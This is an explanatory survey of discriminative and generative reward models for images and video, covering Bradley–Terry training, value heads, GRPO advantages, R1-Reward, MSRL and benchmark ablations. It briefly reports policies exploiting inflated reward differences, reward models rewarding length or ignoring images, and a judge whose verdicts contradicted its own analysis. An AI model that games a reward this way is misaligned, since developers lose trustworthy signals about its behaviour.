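# Discriminative and generative reward models for images and video, and the limits of pairwise benchmarks

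## What a reward model for images and video does

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained to predict which of several responses people would prefer. A multimodal reward model does this for responses that involve images or video, such as an answer to a question about a photograph or clip, or a generated image or video. Because people can't judge every output, developers use the model's predictions to pick the best of several outputs and to train the models that produce them.

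Most recent designs start from a pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone, which takes images or video together with text and produces text. Researchers disagree about how to build on it. Some add an output layer that returns a number, some have the backbone generate a written verdict, and a smaller group scores all the candidates together.

### From a human comparison to a score

*MSRL* (Wang, Huo et al., 2026) illustrates the task with an image and the question "What is the attire of the kayaker?" Suppose the kayaker in the photograph wears a yellow jacket and a black helmet, and four models answer. Answer A mentions the jacket and the helmet. Answer B is just "Yellow". Answer C gets the jacket right but adds gloves that aren't in the photograph. Answer D describes a blue wetsuit. An annotator checks the answers against the photograph and ranks them A, B, C, D, from best to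 worst.

In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 240 prompts with images that users had uploaded to a public demo, gathered answers from eight models, and had annotators rank all eight from best to worst. They then drew four of the eight at random to make a shorter test.

A ranking of responses to a prompt can be split into preference pairs, each made up of the prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Four ranked responses give six pairs, and eight give 28. Annotators compare responses because comparing is easier than scoring. A rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be sure which of two is better (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

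Some preference pairs are made without human annotators. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) built 35,000 pairs of responses about videos by having models answer questions with known answers, then pairing a correct response with an incorrect one. *PosterReward* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 70,000 preferences between generated posters from a panel of three vision-language models, showing each pair to every model twice with the order swapped. A reward model trained on such data learns correctness or the preferences of other models, and it learns human preferences only to the extent that they match.

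To turn pairs into a score, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives about 0.69, so the model predicts that roughly seven people in ten would pick A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

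Training starts with a network whose scores are more or less arbitrary and uses the formula to fit them to annotators' choices. The network scores a pair, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that those scores give to the annotator's choice. With scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B. Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs, which raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

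The score usually comes from a value head, a small layer that outputs a single number. A vision-language model normally ends in a layer that assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the developer replaces that layer with the value head. The model takes in the photograph, the question and one answer, and the value head converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this design standard for vision-language models.

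Adding 10 to the scores of all four kayaker answers leaves every predicted preference the same, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Zhao proves that, in general, shifting all of a reward model's scores for one prompt by any constant doesn't change its fit to the data. So a score of 1.2 means nothing alone, and nobody can safely compare it with a score of 0.9 for an answer about another photograph. Only comparisons within a prompt carry information, and both of the main uses of a reward model need only those comparisons.

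### Two uses: selection and training

The policy is the model that generates the responses. A reward model can select among the policy's outputs or help train it. The simpler use, best-of-N selection, does not change the policy. The policy produces N responses to the same prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the system keeps the top one. With the four kayaker answers, N is 4, and a good reward model ranks answer A first. The gaps between the scores and the order of the other three answers do not affect the result.

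Training asks for more, since every response in the group now affects the result. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces to the DeepSeekMath project. An earlier method, PPO, needed a second network, the critic, to estimate how good a response to expect from a given prompt. *AlphaGRPO* (2026) explains how GRPO does without it: the policy writes several responses to one prompt, and their average reward serves as the expectation. What counts is each response's advantage:

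advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the kayaker question and the reward model gives them 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. (This divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one less than the group size would give ±1.22.) The training step makes the words of the best answer more probable and those of the worst less probable. The two middle answers don't directly contribute to the change because their advantages are zero. GRPO also limits how far a single step can move the policy, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from its starting point.

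Yang and colleagues used this procedure to train Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, for 500 steps on 50,000 open-ended prompts, with four answers to each prompt.

The advantage ignores the overall size of the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same as rewards with proportionally larger gaps. A reward model that scores four answers almost the same can push the policy as hard as one that scores them very differently. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on image generation in which policies learned to exploit these inflated differences. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which *OR Else* (2026) describes as a guard against dividing by zero, but this reduces the inflation only when the rewards are almost identical.

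Dividing by the group's standard deviation also gives lopsided groups more weight. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 when four of eight are correct, and about 2.65 when only one is.

Finally, GRPO compares responses with each other whatever kind of reward model scores them, so a response's advantage depends on the rival responses even when its reward does not. If the worst kayaker answer's reward rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the other rewards stay the same, the advantages of the two middling answers drop from 0 to about −0.58.

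### Judging answers and judging pictures

In the other kind of task, the image is the response rather than part of the question. A user types a caption, an image generator produces several pictures, and the reward model predicts which one people would choose. Wang and colleagues train a single model to judge answers about images, answers about videos, generated images and generated videos.

Both uses carry over to images, and best-of-N selection works on eight pictures just as it does on eight answers. GRPO needs one change, because many current image generators turn random noise into a picture along a fixed path, so the same noise always yields the same picture. *AlphaGRPO* describes adding randomness along the path so that the policy can explore alternatives. The advantage formula stays the same. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) reports a training run of this type that combined several reward models,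 including one for visual quality and one for how well the picture matched the prompt.

The difference is which part of the input is long. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vision-language model also divides a picture into small patches and converts them into visual tokens, which go in the same sequence as the text. The kayaker question is perhaps ten text tokens long, while a photograph can easily take up hundreds of visual tokens.

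Video multiplies this by the number of frames. Wei and colleagues sampled two frames per second, with at most 180 frames per video and 32,000 tokens per input. At that rate, 180 frames cover 90 seconds of footage. Even without any text, the limit would leave fewer than 180 tokens per frame. The responses also count toward the limit, and those in their benchmark, which explain their reasoning at length, average 1,143 tokens.

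Yang and colleagues point out that visual tokens often make up most of the input. A model that scores one answer at a time has to process them again for every answer. If a photograph takes 1,000 tokens and each answer takes 50, scoring four answers separately means processing 4,200 tokens, while putting all four into one input means processing 1,200. Putting several generated images into one input brings no comparable saving, because the images share only a short caption and each has its own visual tokens.

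### Two distinctions that often get confused

Designing a reward model involves choosing how many responses go into one input and what form the verdict takes. Wei and colleagues treat these choices as separate axes, but much of the literature does not distinguish them, because the most familiar models fall into two groups that differ on both.

A discriminative reward model returns a number from its value head and produces no text. A generative reward model, also called a judge, generates its verdict or score as text, often after written reasoning. For the kayaker question, it might compare two answers in a paragraph and end with "A".

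The other choice is how many responses the model receives at once. A pointwise model receives one, a pairwise model two, and a listwise model all of them. In independent scoring, the model scores each response without any others in its input. In joint scoring, it scores several responses from one input that contains them all. A ranked list could come from either method, since a developer can also score responses separately and then sort them.

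A discriminative reward model doesn't have to be pointwise, and a generative one doesn't have to be pairwise, although the familiar ones are. UnifiedReward is a generative model trained on single ratings as well as pairs, and it can write a rating for one picture. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that these ratings are always whole numbers, so two good pictures can easily tie. Yang and colleagues built a discriminative model that takes all the candidates in one input and returns a number for each.

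| Form of the verdict | One response in the input | Two responses | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from a value head | Skywork-VL-Reward | (see below) | Multi-response Molmo2-4B (Yang and colleagues) |
| Generated text | UnifiedReward, rating a single picture | MSRL (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-8B, choosing among all the pictures (Chang and colleagues) |

The cell is open more because of habit than because of any technical obstacle. Yang and colleagues' model can take two responses as easily as four. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) describes a network that takes exactly two images and returns two numbers, though it is small, built for control tasks, and has no vision-language backbone.

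Chang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B judge generated images one at a time, in pairs, and all together, changing only the prompt. The user of a generative reward model can therefore choose how many responses to include in each input.

The second entry in the bottom right cell is the judge used in *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026), which ranks all the correct answers to a visual question in one pass and writes the ranking out as text. It is a slightly odd fit because it is a text-only model that receives the question and the written reasoning but never the image. It can therefore catch an answer that contradicts itself but would miss one that misdescribes the kayaker.

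Some reward models don't fit neatly into the table's division between number and text. VQAScore asks a vision-language model whether a picture shows what the prompt describes, then uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. The score is a number, but it doesn't come from a value head, and Lai and colleagues classify the method as generative. Chang and colleagues similarly read their judge's choice from the probabilities of the first word of its reply. Other models write text before producing a number. MM-RLHF-Reward writes a critique first, and *VideoRewardBench* (2025) has a separate category for it, "semi-scalar". The main model of Lai and colleagues passes a written analysis of the poster to a second network with a value head.

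## The case for scoring each response alone

Most discriminative reward models score each response independently, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for a single response and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a quality of its own.

### Why one response is enough

Training with a reward model aims to make high-scoring responses more likely. Zhao writes the quantity to maximise, for a prompt x and a response y drawn from the policy π, as the average of

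r(x, y) − β × log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x))

The first term is the reward, and the second is a penalty, scaled by β, for drifting from the policy's starting point, π_ref. The formula contains only one response. PPO can work with a single answer to the kayaker question, so a reward model that required two answers would need someone to choose the second.

Human judgements do come in pairs, but the Bradley–Terry model relates them to a score that depends on one response alone. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that each response has a fixed quality score, and that an annotator perceives the true gap between two scores plus random noise from a bell-shaped logistic distribution. The annotator picks whichever response seems better. If answer A has a quality of 1.2 and answer B has 0.4, the annotator picks B only when the noise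 falls below −0.8, which happens about 31% of the time.

Under these assumptions, pairs are enough to train a model that scores one response at a time. The network scores A and B separately, using the same weights. Only the training loss compares the two responses, by subtracting one score from the other.

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the loss pushes A's score up and B's down with equal force, in proportion to the 31% probability the model still assigns to the wrong choice. If the gap grows to 4, that probability falls to about 2% and the pair has almost no further effect. After training, the developer no longer needs the loss or the pairs, only the model, which takes one response and returns one number.

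### From backbone to score

*Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. The model's image encoder converts the photograph into visual tokens, and its language model then processes those tokens, the question and the answer in order. For each token, the language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that can depend on that token and everything before it.

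The hidden state at the answer's last token can contain information from the whole photograph, question and answer. Wang and colleagues attached the value head, a fully connected layer, to this hidden state and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss.

IXC-2.5-Reward, from Zang, Dong and colleagues' *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), gives the value head the average of all the tokens' hidden states instead of the last token's hidden state. This difference probably matters little. When Yang and colleagues tried both options in their joint-scoring model, average accuracy across six benchmarks was 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with averaging.

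The value head is tiny compared with the backbone. Yang and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model has hidden states of 2,560 numbers, so a linear head would need 2,561 parameters. The two-layer head they used has about 2.6 million, less than 0.1% of the model. Almost all of a reward model's ability to interpret images comes from the backbone's earlier training, and both the Skywork and IXC teams froze the image encoder to preserve that ability.

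Building the training pairs took more work than designing the architecture. For Skywork-VL-Reward, Wang and colleagues trained a preliminary reward model on about 200,000 filtered pairs and used it to rescore the data. When a preferred response scored low, or barely above the rejected one, they had GPT-4o write a replacement. They also added human comparisons of answers to science and mathematics problems. The final set had about 190,000 pairs, roughly 70% of them with images. Zang and colleagues used GPT-4o to find responses worse than a known good answer, and used programs to check answers to mathematics problems.

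*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these choices matter by changing one at a time. The table shows some of the results as pairwise accuracy on VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF RewardBench. SiLU is an activation function, a nonlinear step between layers that lets the head compute more than a weighted sum.

| What varied | Setting | VL-RewardBench (%) | MM-RLHF RewardBench (%) |
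|---|---|---|---|
| Value head | One linear layer | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| Value head | Two layers, no activation | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Value head | Two layers, SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| Value head | Three layers, SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| Value head | Five layers, SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |
| Training data | R1-Reward: 200,000 multimodal pairs | 75.6 | 89.4 |
| Training data | MMPR: 2 million multimodal pairs | 78.7 | 64.1 |
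| Training data | Olmo-2: 378,000 text-only pairs | 59.8 | 80.0 |
| Training data | SHP: 348,000 text-only pairs | 35.9 | 68.2 |
| Backbone | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 71.1 | 91.8 |
| Backbone | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 79.8 | 93.5 |
| Backbone | Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 82.8 | 92.9 |
| Backbone | InternVL3, 8 billion | 74.8 | 83.7 |

A reward head with two layers and no activation between them can't compute anything that a single linear layer can't, yet it scores 2.9 points higher on MM-RLHF RewardBench. What appears to be the same default configuration scores 76.5%, 75.6% and 79.8% on VL-RewardBench in the three sets of experiments. Given that much variation, the 5.3-point gain from the SiLU head is suggestive at best. Yang and colleagues also favour a two-layer SiLU head, but in their tests it beat a linear one by only 0.8 points on average.

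The training data made a much bigger difference. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench ranged from 78.7% to 35.9%, which is below chance. More data did not reliably help. MMPR has ten times as many pairs as the R1-Reward set, but training on it led to a score 25 points lower on MM-RLHF RewardBench.

The backbone's model family mattered about as much as its size. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the score on one benchmark by 3 points and lowered it on the other by 0.6, while switching from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to InternVL3-8B lowered the scores by 5 and 9.8 points.

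The final BaseReward model uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two-layer SiLU head and 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets, some multimodal and some text-only. It reaches 82.2% on VL-RewardBench and 91.8% on MM-RLHF RewardBench.

### What independence guarantees

Independent scores always produce a consistent ranking, because sorting numbers can't create a cycle. A model that judges pairs might prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Best-of-N selection among these three would then need an extra rule to pick a winner.

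A model that scores each response alone uses only the prompt and that response, so reordering the candidates or adding another can't change a score. This follows from the model's design, however poor the training data. Developers of a model that takes several responses at once have to train it to ignore their order and then test whether it does.

A system can also store the scores. If the policy later writes a fifth answer to the kayaker question, the reward model needs to score only that answer to rank it with the other four. Scores from several reward models are also easy to combine. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of two models that each reached 79.9% on VL-RewardBench, accuracy rose to 83.4%.

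Scoring N responses individually takes N passes, while comparing every pair takes N(N−1)/2, or N(N−1) if each pair appears in both orders. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO with eight responses per prompt, which required eight scores from BaseReward. R1-Reward, a generative reward model that compares two responses at a time, had to generate 56 written verdicts per prompt, and much of the training time was spent waiting for them. A knockout tournament would find a single winner in seven comparisons, but GRPO needs a reward for every response.

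Independent scores can train a policy. Zang and colleagues used IXC-2.5-Reward with PPO to train a chat model, and the chat model's score on WildVision, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, rose from 37.5 to 74.6. A language model judges the responses in WildVision, which matters for the discussion of length below.

### Costs and replies

The most obvious drawback of scoring each response alone is that the model must process the same image or video again for every answer. Yang and colleagues found that, with four answers, their joint-scoring model was up to 3.9 times as fast as independent scoring on video and about twice as fast on images.

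Much of this computation is avoidable. These language models process their input from left to right, so the hidden states for the photograph and the question do not depend on the answer. A system can compute them once, cache them, and reuse them for every answer. In the earlier example with the 1,000-token photograph, caching cuts independent scoring from 4,200 tokens to 1,200, the same as joint scoring. Yang and colleagues' baseline makes a separate full pass for each answer, so their speedups may overstate joint scoring's advantage over an independent scorer that uses caching. Caching saves little computation for generated images, because each image is itself the response.

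Ties are another problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of ties among the limitations of the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns a probability to each response winning but none to a draw. Wang and colleagues left pairs of equal or nearly equal quality out of the training data for Skywork-VL-Reward. The model then has no examples of two answers that deserve the same score, and GRPO can turn a small, meaningless gap between their scores into a large difference in advantage.

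But the cause here is the training recipe, not independent scoring. A developer could keep the ties and count each one as half a vote for each response, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal. Numerical scores also rarely tie, which helps when a system has to pick one winner. IXC-2.5-Reward got 84.7% on the general questions in VL-RewardBench, far ahead of the generative judges, and Zang and colleagues attribute the gap to the judges' frequent tied verdicts.

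Cyclic preferences are harder to accommodate. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair when the real split is two to one.

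Such cycles occur in real data. Yang and colleagues combined about 94,000 human judgements of answers about videos into a graph with 57,998 preferences between answers, then removed 22% of those preferences to eliminate the cycles. They attributed the cycles to disagreement among annotators. Their removal method was greedy, so removing fewer preferences might have been enough.

Joint scoring can't represent a cycle of preferences within a set of candidates either, because it still gives each response a single number. Best-of-N selection has to return one answer even when the annotators have no consistent favourite. Joint scoring does allow the preference between two answers to change when a third is added, which independent scoring rules out.

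*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) argues that people can reasonably disagree about a response, and that a single score hides this disagreement. It describes a model that generates a different score each time it rates the same response. For one example response, 100 of these scores fell into several separate clusters, while a conventional discriminative model gave the same score every time. This is only one example, and the clusters come from the model rather than from a survey of people.

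*Learning What Matters* (2026) argues that a single score hides the reasons for a preference, so a developer can't tell whether an answer lost because it misread the image or for some other reason. It proposes scoring several dimensions of quality, still in one pass through the network, and then combining the scores. Both proposals change the value head's output without requiring the model to see a second response.

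A reward model may still learn shortcuts. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, it can lower its loss by rewarding length. Zang and colleagues removed training pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues tried dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length and saw no improvement.

Zang and colleagues also found that the chat model trained with PPO scored higher on benchmarks when they dropped their length filter. They attribute this to bias in the benchmarks, where the language models that judge open-ended answers score long ones too highly. A worse reward model can therefore lead to better results on such a benchmark.

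A multimodal reward model can also learn to ignore the image. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested for this by removing the images from the training data. Reward models trained on text alone did well on test data that resembled the training data and poorly on unfamiliar data. This casts some doubt on one of Zhang and colleagues' more surprising results. On a third benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, training on Olmo-2's text-only pairs gave 71.4%, slightly more than the 69.8% from MMPR's two million multimodal pairs. They credit the safety and mathematics content of the text data, but the right choice in many benchmark pairs may also be clear from the text alone.

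Shortcuts like these come from the training pairs, so a model that takes several responses at once could learn them too. Scoring each response alone probably isn't the cause, though it doesn't prevent them.

### Why a score has no fixed zero

The proof that a score means nothing alone is short. Take any reward model r and add an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt x but not on the response:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

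For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, the new difference is

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The difference stays the same, so the loss does too. The shift can also vary from prompt to prompt. Adding 10 to every score for the kayaker photograph and subtracting 3 from every score for a chest X-ray would fit the training pairs exactly as well, so the pairs contain no information about which version is right.

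Selection and GRPO compare responses only within a prompt, so the shift affects neither. Nor does it affect the policy that maximises Zhao's objective. Zhao shows that this policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Adding c(x) multiplies this quantity by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), for every response to the prompt, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

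Problems arise when someone treats a score as an absolute measure of quality. Zang and colleagues used IXC-2.5-Reward to clean training data for other models because low scores often indicated empty answers, hallucinations, or questions that didn't match the image. This requires comparing scores across prompts, which may work because the network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a fault that lowers scores for one photograph tends to lower them for others. But nothing in the loss ensures this, and Zang and colleagues found that average scores differ between types of task. A single cutoff could therefore remove good answers for one type of task and keep bad ones for another.

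Zhang and colleagues rely on absolute scores in one of their training experiments. An answer that matched the known solution received a reward of 1, and any other answer received its BaseReward score, mapped to the range 0 to 1. A wrong answer with a score of 0 would get a reward of 0.5. Adding 5 to every score for that prompt would not change BaseReward's loss, but it would raise that answer's reward to 0.993, almost as much as a correct one gets. The combined reward still beat BaseReward alone on most of their tests, so the scores were evidently usable here.

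One possible fix is to penalise the model during training when the two scores in a pair don't average zero. Zhang and colleagues tried this, and accuracy generally fell as they increased the penalty. Even if it had worked, it would not have produced an absolute scale, because a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones would both average zero.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step that converts scores into probabilities when a score's absolute value matters, such as when blocking unsafe answers or deciding when to pass a question to a stronger model. Calibration needs labels that preference pairs don't provide, such as whether each answer is acceptable on its own.

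## The case for judging in generated text

Developers build a discriminative reward model by removing the layer that predicts the next word. A generative reward model keeps that layer and uses it to write its judgment as text. Supporters of this design argue that training on huge amounts of text has already taught the backbone much of what a judge needs, so the simplest approach is to ask it which response is better.

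### A verdict in one word

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method for a model that judges only text, but the method is essentially the same when the input includes an image. The prompt contains an instruction to compare two responses and return "A" if the first is better or "B" if the second is, followed by the question and both responses. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the verdict is whichever of the two labels is more probable.

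Supervised training is ordinary next-word training with a one-word target. If the annotator preferred the first response, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "A".

A language model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each token. Counting only the two labels,

P("A") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(logit of "A" − logit of "B")))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with logits in place of scores, and a gap of 0.8 again gives 0.69. An independent scorer computes answer A's score from answer A alone, but here both logits come from an input that contains both answers, so replacing answer B can change both logits.

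Wang and colleagues also used label smoothing, which moves a fraction ε of the target probability to the wrong label. Writing d for the gap between the right label's logit and the wrong one's, they show that the loss becomes

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−d))) + ε × d

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap d grows. The second term penalises large gaps. With the paper's setting of ε = 0.1, the total loss falls until d reaches about 2.2, where the model gives the right label a probability of 90%, and rises after that.

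A pairwise judge can also score a single response by comparing it with a reference response. GRAM makes this comparison twice, once in each order, and averages the probabilities that the new response is better. If the probability is 0.8 when the new response comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its reward is 0.7.

### Teaching a model to explain itself

The next step is to have the model write reasons as well as a label. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a vision-language model on 113,000 judgements covering 46,000 images. About 73,000 were ratings of one response and 40,000 comparisons of two. GPT-4o wrote the justifications, and the training loss covered both the judgement and the justification.

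In the comparisons, the preference comes before the reason. A language model writes from left to right, so the reason can't affect the preference. GPT-4o also wrote these reasons after being told which response had won. The resulting model therefore learns to justify a choice rather than reason its way to one.

Later designs have the model write its reasoning before its verdict. Preference data records which response won but seldom the reasoning a judge should have used to decide. Reinforcement learning can train the model without anyone writing that reasoning. The model generates its own reasoning and verdict, a program checks the verdict against the recorded preference, and training makes outputs whose verdicts match more probable.

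### R1-Reward

In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 200,000 preference pairs, roughly half of them from a human-annotated dataset. They shuffled the responses within each pair so that the better one came first half the time. They prompted the model to analyze the two responses side by side and then answer "1" or "2", with no ties allowed.

Reinforcement learning worked poorly when applied directly to the backbone, so supervised training came first. GPT-4o wrote an analysis of each pair, with up to three attempts to reach the recorded preference. One pass through these examples taught the model the task and the format.

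For the reinforcement learning stage, they kept only the pairs on which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had failed all three. These are the hard cases, although some of the failures may be pairs with wrong labels. The reward for each output was

result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term is 1 or 0. The result term checks whether the verdict matches the recorded preference, and the format term checks the layout. The consistency term exists because the model had begun to write analyses favouring response 2 and then answer "1", and training reinforced this contradiction whenever the answer happened to be right. A second vision-language model therefore checked whether the verdict followed from the analysis. A correct, consistent and well-formatted output scores 2, a correct but contradictory one 1.5, and a wrong one at most 0.5. Multiplying by the result term means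 that a wrong answer gets no reward for consistency.

Judging also makes training unstable. With only two possible verdicts, the model soon gets most right. In a batch of 255 correct verdicts and one wrong one, dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong one an advantage of about −16. Zhang and colleagues discarded advantages more than three standard deviations from the mean. They also capped the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities before it entered the loss.

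The model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 64.8% after supervised training and rose to 71.9% after reinforcement learning. Final accuracy was 69.0% without the filter on advantages and 67.4% without the cap. With the unmodified reinforcement learning algorithm, training collapsed and the model produced garbled text.

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) show in *Omni-Reward* that the supervised stage is not always necessary. They trained Omni-RewardModel-R1 from the same backbone with GRPO on only 10,000 pairs, without any analyses from a larger model.

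### MSRL

Reinforcement learning needs many labelled pairs. Pairs with images are expensive but text-only pairs are plentiful, so Wang and colleagues designed MSRL (multi-stage reinforcement learning), which trains a reward model to judge mostly through text and then transfers the skill to images and video.

In the first stage, the model learns the format from 40,000 text comparisons with written reasons. It is then trained with reinforcement learning on 400,000 text pairs, earning one point for the right format and one for the right verdict. The image encoder stays frozen because this data contains no images.

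The second stage replaces each image or video with a caption written by GPT-5, so the task resembles multimodal judging but the input is still text. The model earns an extra 0.2 for naming the type of task correctly. Some of the earlier text pairs stay in the training data so that the model doesn't lose what it learned from them.

A distillation step then introduces the images. The caption-trained model writes several analyses of each pair. The developers keep those that agree with the majority verdict and follow the format, then select the one with the highest confidence. They train the model to produce the caption followed by that analysis from the image itself, so that it learns to describe the image before judging it. The third stage is reinforcement learning on about 20,000 pairs with real images and videos.

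Wang and colleagues tested each part by leaving it out. The full eight-billion-parameter model scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, and a generative baseline trained only on multimodal pairs, without written reasons, scored 66.6%.

| Part of MSRL | Training data | Accuracy without it (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: text | 40,000 explained comparisons, then 400,000 pairs | 68.8 | 7.1 |
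| Stage 2: captions | About 19,000 pairs | 74.3 | 1.6 |
| Stage 2: distillation | Analyses from the caption-trained model | 73.4 | 2.5 |
| Stage 3: images and video | About 20,000 pairs | 72.6 | 3.3 |

The losses from leaving out each stage add up to 14.5 points, while the whole procedure gained only 9.3, so the stages partly rely on each other. The 7.1 points lost without Stage 1 can't all be credited to reinforcement learning on text, because that run also skipped the supervised training. Still, much of the gain seems to come from text, since the model trained without Stage 3 had no reinforcement learning on images and still beat the baseline by 6 points.

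### What written judgement offers

The MSRL result supports the claim that generative judges make good use of a backbone's language ability. Wang and colleagues make the same argument for GRAM and report that, on text, their generative model performed better than a discriminative one on unfamiliar data but worse on familiar data. However, the BaseReward experiments showed that text-only pairs can also help discriminative models.

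A user can also tell a generative judge what to look for. In the kayaker question, answer B, "Yellow", normally loses to the fuller answer A, but someone who wants one-word labels for a photo archive would prefer B and can write that requirement into the prompt. MSRL's standard prompt already includes rules to put accuracy before detail, penalise answers that contain more than the question asked for, and prioritise safety when the request is harmful.

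A discriminative model with a value head can evidently follow instructions too, if it is trained to. Jin and colleagues put the user's criterion into the input of such a model and trained it partly on 69,000 pairs with written criteria. Without those pairs, its accuracy on their benchmark of stated preferences fell from 65.4% to 58.7%. The generative judge's advantage is that its backbone has usually had instruction training already.

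Third, writing lets the model check claims against the image one at a time. In one of Xiong and colleagues' training examples, one response describes a small train with six cars and the other describes one with four red cars, and the critique identifies the number of cars as the deciding error. R1-Reward also works out the answer itself. Asked about a table of zoo visits, it first counts only the people who made no trips, then writes "Wait, re-reading the question" and adds those who made one trip, getting the correct total of 19. A discriminative model has to do any such checking in a single pass, without revising.

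Zhang and colleagues add that comparing responses directly is easier than scoring them separately. They cite the poor results of a value-head model they trained on the same pairs. However, BaseReward reports much better results from a value head with that data.

Fourth, a person can read the reasons and spot a bad verdict. In an example that Wang and colleagues present as a success, the question is what protects a building from the people outside, and both responses correctly say a barrier. MSRL ranks response A higher because response B speculates, for instance by calling the building historic. But the model's own caption also calls the building historic, and its feedback on response A lists speculation about construction work as a fault. The verdict may still be right, but the stated reasons don't support it, which a reader couldn't have learned from a score alone.

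The example also shows that the written reasons for a verdict may not be what caused it. R1-Reward's consistency check makes the verdict agree with the analysis, but it doesn't test whether the analysis is true.

Finally, a generative judge can improve with more computation and no further training. A user can sample several verdicts on the same pair and take the majority. With 15 samples, R1-Reward's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 71.9% to 76.5%. MSRL's rose less, from 75.9% to 77.5% with 16 samples.

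These gains are far smaller than they would be if the errors were independent. A judge with a 72% chance of being right on every pair, independently for each sample, would reach about 97% with 15 votes. R1-Reward must therefore repeat many of its mistakes across samples, and voting can't fix those. At least one of the 15 samples was correct on nearly every pair, but this is very weak evidence for the greater potential that Zhang and colleagues see in the judge. There are only two possible verdicts, so 15 coin flips would include the right one in more than 99.99% of cases.

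### A critique followed by a score

Some developers want both written reasons and a score. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues built MM-RLHF-Reward with two output layers on one backbone. The model takes in the question, the image and one response, and its language layer writes a critique. A value head then computes a score from all four.

The training loss is the sum of the next-word loss on the critique and the Bradley–Terry loss on the scores of a preferred and a rejected response, each accompanied by its own critique. Human annotators wrote accurate but terse critiques, which GPT-4o then expanded under instructions not to add new claims. During training, the value head receives these expanded critiques instead of the model's own, a technique called teacher forcing, because the model's early critiques would be too poor to learn from. In use, however, it receives the critiques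 the model generates.

Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit with a test that counts a question as correct only if the model orders every pair of responses to it correctly. A value head without critiques scored about 50%. Learning from the original human notes added about 5 points, and learning from the expanded notes brought the gain to 17. The test has only about ten questions in each of five categories, so the 17-point gain is stronger evidence than the 5-point gain, which amounts to two or three questions.

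With human-written critiques at test time, the value head reached about 90% accuracy. This suggests that the weak point is the generated critique rather than the step from critique to score. The high accuracy is partly to be expected, though, because an annotator's critique largely reveals which response the annotator preferred. Averaging the scores from several sampled critiques brought no significant improvement.

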